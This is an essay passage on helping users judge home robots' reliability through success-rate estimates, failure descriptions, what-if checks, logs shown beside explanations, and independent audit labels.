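A robot's estimate of its own chances can help people predict whether it will succeed. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an online study that used real results from robots doing kitchen tasks, such as moving a bottle of tea to a refrigerator door. The study recruited 112 people and excluded 11. For each task, people saw some combination of the robot's estimated success rate, its most likely failure, and the same two facts about a similar task it had tried before. They then said how confident they were that the robot would succeed and watched a video of it trying.

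Only the robot's estimate for the task itself significantly improved people's predictions. People who had that estimate predicted correctly 61.9% of the time. Descriptions of likely failures didn't improve predictions, although 63% of people found them useful for the requested task and 71% for the similar one. These descriptions may still help in other ways, such as warning someone to be ready to catch a vase.

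The improvement was modest. The robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts, and Sheidlower and colleagues chose a success or failure video according to each task's real success rate, so someone who always predicted success would have been right about 66% of the time. However, the study probably underestimates how well people predict, because the researchers inferred predictions from a question about confidence and counted "neutral" as a prediction of failure.

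The estimates were also unusually accurate, because they were real success rates that the researchers presented as the robot's own. A home robot's estimates could be badly wrong. Even with accurate estimates, people may have expected too much. When they were most confident of success, the average estimate was only about 76%, so roughly one attempt in four would fail.

A confidence score also doesn't show which answers are wrong. Palod and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores calibrated people's trust but didn't improve their decisions, because people couldn't tell which answers with the same score were right. Explaining where and why the system might fail may be more useful. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites research by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which such explanations improved people's reliance on the AI more than general accounts of its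 reasoning did.

The robot could combine this advice with two-sided arguments. It might say, "It could have been your walking frame, because that is straight ahead. But my sensor detected something much closer than the frame." The woman would then have a reason to doubt the obvious answer.

### What-if questions, logs and audits

If a user can ask the robot what it would do and then watch what it does, she doesn't have to judge the explanation by how it sounds. She could ask, "What would you do if there were a chair on your left?", then put a chair there and see whether the robot does what it said. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) favours interactive counterfactual explanations, but it relies on people's ratings of their own trust, so it can't show that their trust was justified.

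Even a few checks could teach her a good deal. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the robot's what-if answers come true 90% of the time or only 60%. Each answer that comes true multiplies the odds in favour of the better robot by

0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5.

After five right answers in a row, the odds are about 7.6 to 1, so she can be about 88% sure she has the better robot. One wrong answer multiplies the odds by 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, which more than cancels three right ones. She can run this check safely with a chair, but not by falling over. It also tests only whether the robot predicts its own behaviour correctly, which a robot can do without identifying the cause.

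**Showing the log beside the explanation** would give her something to compare it with. The closest evidence again comes from language models. Palod and colleagues describe research by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on the wrong ones. If the robot says it went round her walking frame, a short extract from the log could show an object 35 centimetres away and the frame 1.2 metres away. She could see without training that the explanation doesn't match the log. A full log would probably be useless to her, since even data scientists misread displays made for them. A camera picture of what the robot reacted to, like the reflections in the robot's eyes, might work best.

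An independent audit would save the user from having to check the robot's explanations herself. An auditor could remove the walking frame, close the curtains, compare the robot's behaviour with its explanations and publish the results on a label. Some evidence from medicine supports using labels. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites work by Sendak and colleagues in which labels with information about a model's calibration helped clinical users calibrate their trust better.

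The label would have to show when the explanations fail. Suppose the auditor tests 100 explanations with the curtains closed and finds 95 faithful, then tests 100 in bright sunlight and finds 65 faithful (the numbers are invented). A label that gave only the average, 80%, would leave the user, like the people with Zhang and colleagues' confidence scores, unable to tell which explanations to doubt. With both figures, she could believe the robot when the curtains are closed and look for another cause in bright sunlight.
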